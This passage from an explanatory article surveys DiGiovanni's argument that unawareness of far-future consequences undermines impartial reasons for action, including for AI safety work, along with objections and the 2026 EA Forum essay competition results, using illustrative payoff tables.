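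Avoiding probabilities also means ignoring evidence about them. With the payoffs in the table, strict limits have the higher expected value only if the chance that the risk is high exceeds about 62%. A government with good evidence that this chance is 80% would want to use it. Someone also still has to estimate the payoffs, which may be as uncertain as the probabilities.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

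All three alternatives assume that people can list the outcomes and say how good they are. DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that people can't do this for decisions about the whole future. Many consequences of our actions have never occurred to us, or we have thought of them in very little detail, a problem he calls unawareness. Even "utopia" and "catastrophe" are coarse labels for enormous numbers of different futures.

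He argues that a person who prefers one action to another for the good of everyone affected needs some reason to expect that an ideally informed version of herself, who could add up all the consequences, would judge that the first action is better. She has no such reason if her picture of the consequences is too coarse, and he claims that everyone's picture of the total consequences is that coarse. He concludes that impartial concern for everyone never justifies preferring any action over any other. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

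*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) applies its case for suspending judgment to work on AI safety. Such work does good under some reasonable estimates and harm under others, and DiGiovanni sees no principled way to weigh them. A more careful estimate of the outcome ratio wouldn't help, because a person can know which future she wants without knowing whether her work makes it more likely.

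DiGiovanni disputes the common reply that unknown consequences cancel out because they are as likely to be good as bad, arguing that not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance exactly. If we discovered one new consequence, we would learn something about the others we had missed, and we could no longer assume that they balance.

Michael Dickens objects that the same argument would count against eating a sandwich, which could also have consequences nobody has thought of, yet people eat sandwiches without hesitation. DiGiovanni replies that we understand how sandwiches work and have a long record of eating them safely, while we have neither for the far future. This seems right, but it makes the difference one of degree, and DiGiovanni has no precise way of saying how much ignorance is too much. Geopolitical forecasts fall between sandwiches and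 the far future, and the best forecasters clearly do better than chance on those.

*A case for ignoring unawareness*, by Toby Crisford, argues that unawareness may not be the worst problem. Even someone who knew every possible outcome would have to choose starting probabilities and a scale for comparing values, and there may be no objectively correct choice of either.

The most practical objection is that a rule like maximality recommends almost nothing. DiGiovanni accepts in *Should you go with your best guess?* that the rule permits a very wide variety of actions when beliefs are this imprecise. He thinks the problem may be the ambition to do what is best for the whole universe. Critics correctly say that people have to choose anyway, but having to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to think one option is better than another.

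In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for the best criticisms of the argument and received 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report the winners and the judges' comments in *Results*. Elliott Thornley won first place for showing that a set of probabilities can rule out more than it seems to. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate his reasoning.

| Action | Value in world 1 | Value in world 2 |
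|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 on average | 5 on average |

A person with no idea which world she is in can't say that either A or B is better than C. But tossing a coin between A and B has a higher expected value than C whatever the probabilities of the worlds are, so she has a reason not to choose C. This weakens the case for policies that people favour because they do tolerably well in every world, as C does. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst result could still prefer C, because it guarantees 4 while the coin toss may leave her with 0.

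Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, liked the argument but thought the options it doesn't rule out have very weak support. Staying at a relatively responsible AI lab might be the best choice under one set of probabilities and a terrible one under another set that favours leaving and campaigning for a pause. He would rather decide based on other moral considerations.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with the degree to which one action is better than another. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of the two actions' expected-value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. In the earlier example, with a value ratio of 1 and utopia worth 100 points, the expected value of survival runs from −5 to 19, so the midpoint is 7 and the half-width is 12. An empty universe is worth exactly 0, so survival is better to a degree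 of 7/12, or about 0.58, although maximality gives no verdict.

Clifton worries that the edges of such ranges are hopelessly vague. If the person's upper limit for the probability of catastrophe had been 25% instead of 10%, the range would run from −20 to 19 and the degree would be slightly below zero. The measure always produces a value, but that value can depend on the most extreme probability she would consider, which is probably the one she has thought about least.

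The other second-place essay defended bracketing, or setting aside the consequences a person can't assess and acting on the rest. DiGiovanni thinks people who accept this approach should arguably focus on near-term causes, in which case they would have no use for an outcome ratio. But he doubts that bracketing gives clear advice even on those causes, because a donation to a malaria charity also helps some people in the far future and harms others. The three judges said the essays had not significantly changed their minds, but DiGiovanni was one of them, so the panel was not a neutral test of his argument.
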